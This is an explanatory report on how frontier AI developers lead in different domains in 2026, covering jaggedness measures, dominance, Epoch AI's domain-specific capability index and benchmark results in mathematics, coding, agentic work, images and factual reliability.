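# Uneven capability profiles and domain-specific leads among frontier AI developers

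## What does it mean for an AI developer to be ahead?

Frontier AI developers are the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI systems. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. In 2026, different companies lead at different kinds of work, so the common picture of a race with one leader fits badly. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in late summer, and the research institute Epoch AI compared it with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* found Astra ahead in mathematics and Fable 5.1 ahead in software engineering. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, made a broader claim, calling the model the world's most intelligent and listing software engineering among its strengths.

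A *model* is a single trained AI system, such as GPT-6 Astra, and a *developer* is the company that trains it. Researchers compare models with *benchmarks*, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. A benchmark becomes less useful for comparing the best models as their scores approach the maximum. OpenAI reported that Astra scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a collection of very difficult mathematics problems, which leaves almost no room for a better model to score higher.

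A *domain* is a family of related tasks, such as mathematics or cybersecurity. A model's *capability profile* is the set of its separate results in each domain. A developer's profile takes the best result from any of its models in each domain, so it may combine results from different models. The *frontier* is the best performance that any model has reached by a given date, overall or in one domain. A *lead* is the margin between one developer's best model and another's, measured in points or in the months a rival needs to reach the same score.

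A *composite index* is a single score computed from many benchmarks. One example is Epoch AI's Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Epoch AI estimates that the frontier on this index has risen by about 14 points a year since the first "reasoning" models appeared in September 2024. The index also has versions for single domains. In Epoch AI's example, a model with a general ECI of 155 and a mathematics ECI of 160 does as well on mathematics tests as expected of a model with a general ECI of 160.

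### Jagged compared with people

Writers on AI call an uneven capability profile "jagged". They usually mean that AI is good and bad at different things than people are. The word can also mean that one developer's models are good and bad at different things than another's, which is the meaning that matters for judging which developer is ahead.

The comparison with people is the older use. In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, Dell'Acqua, Rajendran and colleagues (2023) used "frontier" to mean the border between tasks that AI can and can't do, not the record held by the best model. The related phrase "jagged intelligence" goes back to the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, according to a footnote in *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?* (2026). Dell'Acqua and colleagues ran an experiment with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. Some worked without AI, some had GPT-4, and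 some had GPT-4 plus a short introduction to prompting.

Harvard Business School's *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (2026), which marked the paper's publication in a journal, reports that consultants with GPT-4 finished 12.2% more subtasks on a product-innovation exercise, worked roughly 25% faster and produced work that graders rated about 32% higher. The other exercise was a brand strategy case whose decisive clue was in interview notes rather than in the spreadsheet. Consultants without AI got it right 84.5% of the time, compared with 70.6% for those with GPT-4 and 60% for those who also had the prompting lesson. GPT-4 is long obsolete and the border has moved, so these figures don't describe current models. The more lasting observation is that two tasks that look equally hard to a person can lie on opposite sides of the border, and the person has no warning of which side they are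 on.

*A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) models this mathematically. It places all possible tasks along a line. At points scattered randomly on the line (a Poisson process), the AI has the right answer. Between them it has to interpolate, while the true answer varies as a Brownian motion (a continuous random path). The expected squared error is zero at the known points and largest in the middle of a gap, where it is proportional to the gap's length. Adding points shortens the gaps on average, but because their lengths are random, a few long ones remain, and the user can't see where they are.

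To measure how far a model's profile differs from a human one, Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, start from the model's score x on each task, subtract the human average μ and divide by the human standard deviation σ:

z = (x − μ) / σ

They clip each z-score at some limit, such as ±3, so that one skill far above human level doesn't outweigh the rest. The list of z-scores is the model's jaggedness profile, and the standard deviation of the list is its jaggedness index, J.

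Their worked example uses only two benchmarks and is meant purely as an illustration. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 13.20 on AIME 2025, a mathematics contest. The human average was 6.24 with a standard deviation of 3.5, so z is 1.99. On the visual puzzles of ARC-AGI-1, the same model scored 41% against a human average of 64.2%, so z is −1.02. Together, these results give a J of 1.50. Gemini 3 Pro, the successor to Gemini 2.5 Pro, improved on both tests but much more on the puzzles, and J fell to 0.91.

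J measures how unevenly a model performs across tasks relative to people, not how well it performs overall. A model exactly two standard deviations better than people at every task has a J of zero, and so does a model exactly two standard deviations worse. A J of zero therefore doesn't mean human-level performance. The index can't be used to decide who is ahead, and Morris and colleagues don't propose it for that.

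Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives a well-known example of uneven capability. Google's Gemini Deep Think scored 35 points, enough for gold, at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, but the best model on ClockBench, a test of reading analogue clocks, got only about half the clock faces right in March 2026. People get about 90% right. By September, the top score had risen to 66.7%, achieved by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Illingworth (2026) in *AI Has No Idea What Your Week Costs*.

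The contrast is a little unfair, since the medal and the clock record belong to different companies. In March, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 was the best model at reading clocks, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 8.9%. Although AI trailed people at this task, OpenAI was far ahead of Anthropic.

### Jagged compared with each other

Neither kind of unevenness says much about the other. Suppose every developer's models were brilliant at algebra and hopeless with clocks. All of them would be jagged against people, in the same places, and one company could still lead in both algebra and clocks. Or suppose two models beat people by about the same comfortable margin in mathematics and in programming, with the first a hair better at mathematics and the second a hair better at programming. Neither is noticeably jagged against people, yet the lead is divided. (There is one strict link. If two models both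 had a J of exactly zero, and neither had hit the clipping limit, one of them would have to match or beat the other everywhere.)

A result similar to the algebra-and-clocks case appeared in October 2026. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (Guo, Gu et al., 2026) tested 25 models from eight developers on 522 questions about pictures and video clips, of a kind people answer at a glance, such as whether a car would fit between two parked ones or why somebody stopped running after a bus. People got 93.1% right, while the best model, GPT-6 Astra, got 53.6%.

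The models also tended to fail in the same ways. Social understanding was the weakest of the four domains for 21 of the 25 models. On questions that five or more models failed, a median of 80% of the models that failed did so for the same reason. *Introducing Humanity's Sixth Sense (HSS)* (2026), by Elorian, which built the test with Scale AI, shows six pictures on which Astra, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash each gave the same wrong answer on all three attempts. In one, the models had to tell the direction of the wind from a striped flag. The wind is blowing toward the camera, but all three answered that it blew from right to left.

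These are the percentages of correct answers that Guo and colleagues report, by domain:

| | Temporal and causal | Physical and spatial | Social | Abstract and contextual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97.0 | 94.9 | 89.1 | 89.2 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.2 | 53.6 | 46.1 | 55.6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 44.0 | 44.9 | 34.8 | 55.6 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 43.3 | 37.5 | 40.0 | 48.4 |

The developers share the same weak spots, with every model far below people in every column, but one developer still leads. Astra is first in three columns and level with Opus 5.5 in the fourth, and none of the other 22 models beats it in any column. Guo and colleagues did not test Google's newer Gemini 4 models, which might have changed this.

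### Dominance

One model *dominates* another if it is at least as good in every domain and better in at least one. On the test above, Astra dominates the other 24 models.

Dominance is useful because it ranks two models without anybody having to decide how much each domain counts. Let a and b be the two models' scores in a domain, and let w be the weight, zero or more, given to that domain. The difference between the models' weighted averages is the sum of w × (a − b) over all domains. If the first model dominates, no term in that sum is negative, so the first model can't come out behind, whatever the weights. If neither model dominates, each is better somewhere, and either can be made to win by putting nearly all the weight on a domain where it leads. Any ranking of such a pair therefore depends on a judgment about which domains matter more, even if nobody has stated it.

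Dominance also does not need a common unit. It depends only on how models rank within each domain, so nobody has to decide how many points in mathematics are worth ten points in programming.

Neither Opus 5.5 nor Gemini 3.8 Flash dominates the other, because Opus 5.5 scores higher in three domains and Gemini scores 5.2 points higher in social understanding. With equal weights on the four domains, Opus 5.5 leads by about two and a half points. A buyer who put half the weight on social understanding and split the rest evenly would narrowly prefer Gemini. Neither ranking deserves much confidence, because Guo and colleagues put the uncertainty on each model's overall score at nearly four points either way, and single domains rest on fewer questions.

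However, dominance often fails to rank two models. If two models were evenly matched and a coin toss decided each domain, the chance that one of them would lead in all k domains would be 2 × (1/2)^k, which is one in eight for four domains and one in 128 for eight. Real results are less random, because a model that is stronger in one domain tends to be stronger in others, but each extra domain is still another chance for the sweep to fail. Neither Astra nor Fable 5.1 dominates, because one leads in mathematics and the other in software engineering, and no result in a third domain could change that.

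### Four things "ahead" can mean

When no developer dominates, calling one ahead may mean that it has the best overall score. A composite index always produces a leader and is a reasonable quick check on whether a model is anywhere near the frontier. But no leader stays on top for long. According to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, Claude Opus 5.5 had joined GPT-6 Astra at the top of Epoch AI's index, the ECI, by 23 October. The successors Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra have since taken over. The leader also depends on the index. The ECI put GPT-6 Astra above Fable 5.1, while Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) ranked Fable 5.1 higher.

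The model with the best overall score may not lead in most domains. In Artificial Analysis' *VIALS-AA* (2026), a test of interpreting scientific images, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had the best overall score, 64%, but led in only three of the eight domains. Counting the domains in which a developer leads still involves weighting, because every domain counts equally, however large or small the lead. The result therefore depends on how the domains are divided. If mathematics is split into algebra, geometry and number theory, a company that leads in all three has three wins instead of one.

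Being ahead can also mean leading in the domain that matters for a particular purpose. A bank that wants a programming assistant has little use for olympiad geometry. This meaning is the easiest to defend because it openly puts all the weight on one domain, but it is hard to find a benchmark that resembles the purpose. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's work. None met the institute's standard for an employee, including the two at the top of its index, so a model can be ahead of every rival and still not be good enough for the job.

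Finally, "ahead" can refer to a developer's best system, released or not. A public model is available to outsiders through an app, a paid API, or a download. An unreleased model is available only within the company or to a few chosen partners. Staged releases make this distinction less clear. For example, OpenAI gave Astra to a limited set of organizations first and to paying customers over the following days.

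Public rankings can't show who is ahead in this sense, most obviously because they leave out unreleased models. Epoch AI requires results on at least four benchmarks before it gives a model a general ECI, and at least two within a domain for a domain score. A model that nobody outside its developer can run will normally have neither score unless the developer publishes results. Such a model may still be doing important work. In its release-day announcement, OpenAI credited Astra with having helped to solve long-standing open problems in mathematics, which would have been done before the release.

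Release timing can also make a developer look ahead when it is behind. Suppose one company finishes a model in January but holds it back until September, while a rival finishes a slightly weaker one in June and releases it in July. The rival leads every public ranking for two months, even though the first company has had the stronger model since January.

Developers also publish some of their own figures. Anthropic assessed the model Claude Mythos Preview on its own version of the ECI, which combined internal and external benchmarks, according to the online note *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*. But outsiders can't rerun an internal benchmark, and a comparison would require a rival to run the same tests at about the same time and publish the result. Without that, a developer's best public score is only a lower bound on what its best model can do, and two lower bounds, however precise, aren't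 enough to tell which developer's model is more capable.

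## Which developers lead in which domains?

In autumn 2026, OpenAI had the best scores in mathematics and in operating a computer, Anthropic had the best result on paid freelance projects, and Google's models made far fewer wrong guesses about facts than either rival's. Software engineering had long been Anthropic's strength, but by September it still led on some tests and not on others. Most of these results come from single benchmarks, though Epoch AI's index, the ECI, also has domain versions for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity.

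### How a domain-specific ECI works

The method, which Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* sets out, predicts a model's score on a benchmark from three numbers. C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is a slope that controls how quickly scores rise with capability:

predicted score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model whose capability (C) equals the benchmark's difficulty (D) should score 50%. The predicted score is 88% if α(C − D) is 2 and 98% if it is 4, so going from 88% to 98% takes as much extra capability as going from 50% to 88%. Benchmarks therefore separate models poorly near the top, where a slip on one question can change a score more than a real difference in ability.

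For the general index, Epoch AI estimates all of these numbers together, using every model's results on every benchmark. For a domain index it keeps D and α at their values from the general fit, drops the results from other domains, and looks for the C that best fits what is left. The best C is the one that minimizes

Σ (predicted score − observed score)² + λ Σ C²

where λ is a small number that stops the fit from running off to extreme values. (The full formula also penalizes large values of α and D, but these are fixed, so that part can't change the answer.)

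On a hypothetical mathematics benchmark with a difficulty of 160 and a slope of 0.2, a model with a general ECI of 155 should score about 27%. If it scores 50% instead, it is performing on that test like a model with an ECI of 160. With several mathematics benchmarks, the fitted value is the single ECI that best explains all the scores.

Epoch AI then rescales the results so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150, as on the general index. This makes domain scores easy to compare with overall scores, but it means they can't show whether AI is improving faster in one domain than in another. If AI had improved enormously at mathematics and only slightly at programming between those two models, both domain indices would still rise by 20 points. Domain scores can show a sudden jump by one model, or one company's models going from weak to strong in a domain relative to other companies'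 models.

"Difficulty" here means difficulty for AI. A task that people find easy counts as hard if most models fail it.

To estimate the uncertainty, Epoch AI repeats the fit about 10,000 times. Each repetition uses slightly different values for difficulty and slope, and a random resample of the model's results in the domain. The 90% interval runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile. For a model with the minimum of two benchmarks, half of the resamples contain the same benchmark twice. A gap of two or three points between models with so few results is weak evidence that one is better.

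### Epoch AI's breakdown of GPT-6 Astra

After OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, Lee used these scores to compare it with its rivals. Astra's general ECI was 166, against 164 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and 162 for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Its Math ECI was a record 170, four points above its general score, but its SWE ECI, which measures software engineering, was 164, two points below. Fable 5.1 had a higher SWE ECI of 167, three points above its own general score.

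The overall scores have since changed, and by 23 October Mantell and Stewart were reporting 169 for Astra and 166 for Fable 5.1. Epoch AI fits the index to all its data at once, so new models and new test results can shift a model's score even when its own results stay the same. Lee's domain scores are therefore best compared with overall scores from the same fit. Comparing Astra's SWE ECI of 164 with its October overall score of 169 would give a weakness of five points instead of two.

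In November, Epoch AI switched the general index to a Bayesian method, which gives the probability that one model is more capable than another. In that month's issue of *The Epoch Brief*, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) put the chance that Astra was more capable overall than Fable 5.1 at 99%. They put the chance that Astra was more capable than Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, which had shared the top spot with it in October, at 72%. Fable 5.1 could still be the better programmer, because the 99% applies to general capability and not to any one domain.

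Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, and it reached 174 on the general index, five points above Astra. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that the model barely improved on Opus 5.5 in some benchmarks but improved a great deal in others. The biggest gain was on freelance work.

### Mathematics and science

On the hardest tier of FrontierMath, OpenAI reported 97.6% for Astra, 87.8% for Fable 5.1 and 83.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's score fits 40 correct answers out of 41 and Fable 5.1's fits 36, so a later model could beat Astra by one problem at most. GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, leaves about as little room for improvement. Astra scored 96.0%, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash 95.3% and Fable 5.1 93.7%.

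Open problems have become the more interesting comparison because nobody can memorize the answers and there is no maximum score. OpenAI published two results on gaps between prime numbers when it launched Astra. Mathematicians had known for more than a decade that infinitely many pairs of primes are at most 246 apart, and Julia Stadlmann had recently reduced this bound to 240. Astra helped reduce it to 186. The other result, on unusually large gaps, improved a term that had stood for more than 80 years.

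According to the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026), OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture on 6 October. The conjecture implies that for many optimization problems, doing even slightly better than the standard approximation methods is NP-hard, meaning no efficient algorithm can do it unless P equals NP. OpenAI also proved that L = BPL, which means that random choices add no power to computations with very little memory.

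On 20 November, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He found it with Claude, according to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026), by the newsletter Understanding AI. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and Lean's community certified it the next day. The proof also covers the generalized hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, a family of functions related to the one in Riemann's conjecture.

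OpenAI's next major result came two weeks later, in six papers dated 4 December. An internal model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, as the news site GeekRadar reported in *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026). The conjecture held that any four-dimensional space that can be continuously matched to the ordinary sphere can also be smoothly matched to it. The model constructed "exotic" spheres that can be matched to the ordinary one continuously but not smoothly. The proof assistant Lean has checked the main result.

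These results are hard to turn into a ranking. Each company chooses which problems to work on and which successes to publish, and the amount of human help varies. Alpöge, for example, guided the approach to the Riemann hypothesis until late in the work. In October, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) reports that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each. The manuscripts contained solutions or progress on 372 of them, about 9%. Of these results, that rate is the closest to a test score because it counts failures too, but it can't be used to rank developers unless a rival tries the same problems.

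OpenAI has the broader record in mathematics, but Anthropic has the most famous single proof. Some of OpenAI's results, including those on exotic spheres, come from models the public can't use. These results are evidence about the company's best system, so they shouldn't be added to Astra's capability profile.

Anthropic has shown considerable skill in a related task, turning known proofs into checkable code. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 formalized the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours during pre-release testing. The same model solved two open problems in black hole physics.

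In the other sciences, the leader depends on whether the test consists of questions or research tasks. In OpenAI's own launch figures, Fable 5.1 led Astra with tools by 65.0% to 57.2% on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level questions. Astra led by 64.6% to 52.6% on Terminal-Bench Science, where models carry out research tasks on a computer's command line. Astra also led on HealthBench Professional, a medical test, with 63.4% against 60.9% for Claude Fable 5, the best-scoring Claude model.

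### Software engineering

In June, Anthropic had a large lead on SWE-Bench Pro, which uses real tasks from public code repositories. The technology news site The Decoder reported that Claude Fable 5 scored 80.3%, compared with 58.6% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Outsiders had trouble testing Fable 5 themselves. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* explained that the model's safeguards could hand a request to a weaker model, which happened every time on the coding benchmark ProgramBench.

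By September the picture was much less clear. Lee's SWE ECI put Fable 5.1 three points ahead of Astra, but OpenAI's launch announcement called Astra the best software engineering model to date and gave these scores:

| Test | GPT-6 Astra | Fable 5.1 | Fable 5 | Opus 5 | Gemini 3.8 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 57.9 | 55.8 | 44.5 | 52.6 | 19.1 |
| DeepSWE v1.1 | 74.1 | 67.4 | 69.9 | 73.7 | 73.8 |
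| FrontierCode 1.1 Extended | 64.5 | 63.6 | 64.9 | 63.6 | 56.3 |
| FrontierCode 1.1 Main | 53.3 | 50.9 | 53.5 | 53.4 | 43.6 |
| Coding Agent Index v1.4 | 67.0 | – | 67.2 | 68.1 | 61.2 |

Astra beats Fable 5.1 on every test with scores for both, the opposite of what the SWE ECI shows. But two older Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Opus 5, have the top scores in the last three rows. Most of these margins are under a point. On FrontierCode, OpenAI gave Astra an extra instruction to write clean code that a project could accept, similar to the one it uses in its own coding product.

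On 9 September, the independent tester Artificial Analysis (2026) scored Astra and Fable 5.1 equally at 62 on its Coding Agent Index, ahead of Opus 5 at 60 and Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 at 54. Each model ran in its developer's own coding program, OpenAI's Codex or Anthropic's Claude Code, so the scores partly reflect those programs. Astra cost about 40% less per task. On DeepSWE, Astra scored 68% and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 72%, although OpenAI's own figures for the same benchmark put Astra slightly ahead. Since two testers disagreed about which of OpenAI's models is better, a lead of a point or two over another company's model means very little.

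Google caught up in coding in the autumn. Gemini 4 Argon matched Astra with a perfect score on the programming problems of the International Olympiad in Informatics, according to Vals AI's *AI Benchmarks for Real-World Tasks*. Olympiad problems are short and self-contained, unlike most engineering work, but in November the newer Gemini 4 Neon also roughly matched Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 as a coding agent, at about half the cost per task, according to Artificial Analysis's *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026). The safest conclusion is that Anthropic no longer led software engineering alone at the end of the year.

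The top models were just as close in cybersecurity. In October, Astra and Opus 5.5 both scored 171 on the Cyber ECI, an index for which Epoch AI adds 34 security benchmarks to its usual collection.

### Agentic work

Anthropic's clearest lead is in agents, which are AI systems that use software tools to carry out jobs in many steps. The Remote Labor Index gives agents freelance projects that clients once paid for and measures how often their work is at least as good as a human professional's. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025), which introduced the benchmark, reported 2.5% for the best agent. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

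Anthropic's score was double that of its best rival, a far bigger margin than any in the software table. But that rival was OpenAI's September model, and OpenAI has since released GPT-6.2 Astra, so Anthropic's lead may now be smaller.

Epoch AI found no such gap in October when it tested six models on 11 tasks from its own office work, including designing graphics, building interactive data tools, researching data centers and planning experiments. Each model had its own workspace and Google account, about as much background as a new employee would get, and one attempt without help. Mantell and Stewart report that Fable 5.1 and Astra roughly tied. With only 11 tasks, the tests could easily have missed a modest difference between them. The leading models did best on well-defined jobs such as coding and data analysis, and worst on work that required judgment about what to do.

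OpenAI leads on SpireClimb, Epoch AI's benchmark based on *Slay the Spire*, a strategy video game in which players build a deck of cards. Models must plan far ahead, click on the right things and keep playing for a long time without assistance. Astra won 98% of its runs at the basic difficulty. At the hardest difficulty, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol won 20% and Astra 17%, while the other models tested won almost none. Top human players win an estimated 85%.

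The game is nearly a decade old, so the models' training data might include a lot of writing about it. Epoch AI therefore also tested them on the sequel, which came out in 2026, and Astra won 35% of its runs at the hardest setting. That setting is easier than the original's, so the higher win rate doesn't mean that Astra plays the sequel better, but it does suggest that Astra's success doesn't come only from memorized advice.

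The leader on business tasks also depends on the test. In September, Artificial Analysis ranked Astra first on AutomationBench-AA, a test of routine business workflows, with 69% against 67% for SpaceXAI's Grok 4.6. OpenAI's announcement gives Astra 41.4% on AutomationBench because Artificial Analysis runs its own version of the test. Scores from the two versions aren't comparable. Google held the top two places on Finance Agent v2 when Vals AI tested Gemini 4 Argon, with 65.4% for Argon and 61.4% for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

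A new model can improve at one kind of office work and get worse at another. AA-Briefcase tests models on multi-week projects with thousands of source files and gives them chess-style ratings based on head-to-head comparisons of their work. Astra rated about 90 points above GPT-5.6 Sol, which on the usual scale means winning about 63% of comparisons between the two. But Sol, the older model, ranked first for the presentation quality of its documents. Astra also rated about 45 points below Sol on GDPval-AA, which covers tasks from 44 occupations. Astra averaged only 24 turns per task, compared with 45 for Sol and 60 for Fable 5.1, so it may have been stopping too early.

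The same split appears among Anthropic's own models. Fable 5.2 is the company's best model for difficult technical projects, but Opus 5.5 is better for polished reports. Mowshowitz points out that Opus 5.5 kept its lead over the larger and more expensive Fable 5.2 on both GDPval-AA and AA-Briefcase, where a judge compares finished work.

OpenAI's Astra leads Opus 5 on the agentic benchmark ARC-AGI-3, but the size of the lead depends on the test setup. The benchmark puts a model in unfamiliar game-like environments and measures how efficiently it works out what to do. OpenAI announced a score of 99.9% for Astra. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, recorded that score with an adapter for OpenAI's system but 62.7% with its standard setup, according to the news site EconoTimes (2026). OpenAI said that its version changed two settings to match real-world use better and wasn't aimed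 at this test in particular. OpenAI's table lists Opus 5 at 30.2%, so Astra's score is about double that with the standard setup and more than triple with the adapter.

### Images, sound, computers and robots

A *multimodal* model handles other kinds of information besides text. OpenAI and Google split the lead on still images. OpenAI's Astra had the best score on the everyday pictures and clips in Humanity's Sixth Sense, and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had the best score on the scientific images in VIALS-AA. Astra also improved sharply at reading sheet music. OpenAI reported that it scored 0.84 on transcribing string quartets, compared with 0.19 for GPT-5.6 Sol, where 1 is a perfect transcription. OpenAI gave no scores for rival models.

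Anthropic leads in building three-dimensional scenes. EconoTimes' *Claude Fable 5.2 Tops 3D Scene Benchmark With 1,271 Elo* (2026) reported that on 10 November, Fable 5.2 had a rating of 1,271 on AA-3D, a set of 55 tasks that each require an interactive scene. Two other Anthropic models, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5, had ratings of 1,204 and 1,202. Fable's lead over Sonnet is unlikely to be chance, because the lower end of Fable's 95% interval (1,246) was above the upper end of Sonnet's (1,232).

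Some of the leading models don't handle sound or video at all. Fable 5.2 accepts text and images and produces only text, according to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra (max)* lists the same inputs and outputs for Astra. A general index built from text and image tests doesn't measure audio ability, so a model can rank first on it and still be unable to listen to a phone call.

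For computer use, the evidence favors OpenAI. OSWorld 2.0 tests whether models can operate ordinary desktop software by looking at the screen and using the mouse and keyboard. OpenAI's Astra scored 72.6%, Anthropic's Opus 5 scored 70.2% and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7%. In OpenAI's simulations, Astra needed about 40 minutes per task and Sol about 75. On ScreenSpot-Pro, which tests whether a model can find the right item on a crowded screen, Astra scored 92.7% and Claude Fable 5 scored 87.3%. OpenAI's table has no Fable 5.1 score for either test. OpenAI left out Anthropic's published OSWorld result for that model because it used modified tasks and grading. Astra's leads are therefore over older Claude models, and not necessarily over Anthropic's best model at the time.

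Two companies can claim to be ahead in robot control. Anthropic tested Fable 5.2 on RoboDojo, in which an AI uses camera images to control a simulated two-armed robot. Fable 5.2 beat the other general-purpose models tested under the same conditions and most systems built specifically for robots, even though it had no specific training for some of the tasks. Later in November, Artificial Analysis published a test with a simulated humanoid robot. Each model got five practice attempts at each of ten tasks, kept the notes and code it had written, and then faced ten new scenes per task with different rooms and lighting. GPT-6.2 Astra did best, succeeding in 61 of the 100 scenes, according to *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026). Both claims may be correct, because controlling two arms is a different enough skill from controlling a whole body.

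### Factual reliability

The order of the developers changes most sharply when the test penalizes guessing. AA-Omniscience, by Artificial Analysis, asks difficult factual questions and lets the model decline to answer. Its "hallucination rate" covers only the questions that the model didn't get right, and is the share of those on which it gave a wrong answer instead of admitting that it didn't know. These are the rates from articles that Artificial Analysis published in late October and November 2026:

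| Model | Developer | Wrong-guess rate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon (high effort) | Google | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high effort) | Google | 11% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (maximum effort) | Anthropic | 50% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (maximum effort) | OpenAI | 59% |

If two models each answered half of 1,000 questions correctly, one with Argon's rate and the other with GPT-6.2 Astra's, the first would give 20 wrong answers and the second 295. The gaps between the leading companies in mathematics and software engineering are all far smaller.

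A model that declined every question would have a rate of zero, so a low rate doesn't mean that a model knows more. Artificial Analysis therefore counts accuracy separately. Version 5 of its general index gives accuracy on this test 10% of the total weight and avoiding wrong guesses 5% (Artificial Analysis, 2026), so even a very large advantage in caution changes the overall score only a little. The Google models also ran at a different effort setting from the other two, though this is unlikely to explain gaps of 39 points or more.

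OpenAI had made a big improvement in September, when Artificial Analysis measured a rate of 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 51% for GPT-6 Astra, which also answered more questions correctly. The 59% measured for GPT-6.2 Astra in November does not show that it was worse than GPT-6 Astra, because Artificial Analysis revised the test in late October, removing questions that had become too easy or were public, correcting faulty ones and adding new ones.

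### How long domain leads last

A lead in overall capability can last only weeks. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro took the record on Epoch AI's Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) on 31 March 2025 with a score of 144.6, and OpenAI took it back 16 days later when o3 scored 147.1. The two scores' uncertainty ranges overlapped, so the lead may not have actually changed. Anthropic led in June 2026, OpenAI in September and Anthropic again in November. A company that is well behind can also catch up quickly. Google's best score rose from 157 in early September to 166 in October.

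The domains in which a company is relatively strong have changed more slowly. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (May 2026) compared Claude models' domain scores with their overall scores. Claude did better than expected at software engineering in most generations and worse than expected at mathematics. This pattern is regular enough that researchers have nicknamed a statistical dimension "Claudiness".

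A model can be relatively strong in a domain without leading it. One with an overall score of 150 and a software score of 153 is relatively strong at software, but it trails a rival that scores 155 in both. The pattern does offer a reasonable guess about where a company's next model will do best. The guess held up in software engineering, where Fable 5.1 in September again scored three points higher than it did overall.

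The old pattern, which suggested OpenAI would stay ahead in mathematics, did not hold. There were signs of change in the spring, when Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 had Math ECIs within a point of their overall scores. In June, Claude Fable 5 scored 88% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored about 75%, according to The Decoder. Anthropic's Opus 4.5 had been below 10% as recently as early 2026.

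Few people could use Fable 5 for a while because Anthropic suspended access to it after a US government directive, according to the news site ProPakistani. OpenAI's next attempt, GPT-5.6 Sol, reached only 83.0% on the same test, short of Fable 5's record. Astra passed that record in September, about three months after Fable 5 set it.

Anthropic's lead in software lasted through most generations of Claude, longer than its lead in mathematics, but it also shrank quickly. Fable 5 was almost 22 points ahead of GPT-5.5 on SWE-Bench Pro in June, and by 9 September the two companies were level on the Coding Agent Index. These are different tests, so the results don't show a 22-point lead falling to zero. Terminal-Bench 4.0 shows more clearly how quickly OpenAI was improving. By OpenAI's own figures, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 37.3% and Astra scored 57.9%, which moved the company from well behind Fable 5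 to slightly ahead of Fable 5.1 in a single release.

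## Do benchmark scores reflect one ability or several?

GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 split the lead in mathematics and software engineering, but either would easily beat any model from 2024 at both. One dimension accounts for most of the differences between models of different ages and sizes, so scores collected over several years look like a single ability that keeps rising. Scores from one autumn look much more mixed, because that dimension is a poor guide to which of two current rivals is better in a particular domain.

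### Correlations, components and factors

The *correlation* between two benchmarks is a number from −1 to 1. It is close to 1 if the models that do well on one also do well on the other, and close to 0 if a model's score on one gives no clue about its score on the other. A *rank correlation* ignores the scores themselves and compares only the order in which the models finish. For n models, where d is the difference between a model's positions on the two benchmarks,

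rank correlation = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Suppose ten models finish in the same order on a mathematics test and a programming test, except that the top two swap places. The ranks differ by 1 for two models and by 0 for the rest, so the Spearman rank correlation is 1 − 12/990, or 0.99, yet a different model leads each test. Correlations are therefore very poor evidence about which model leads, although they are good evidence about whether benchmarks measure similar things.

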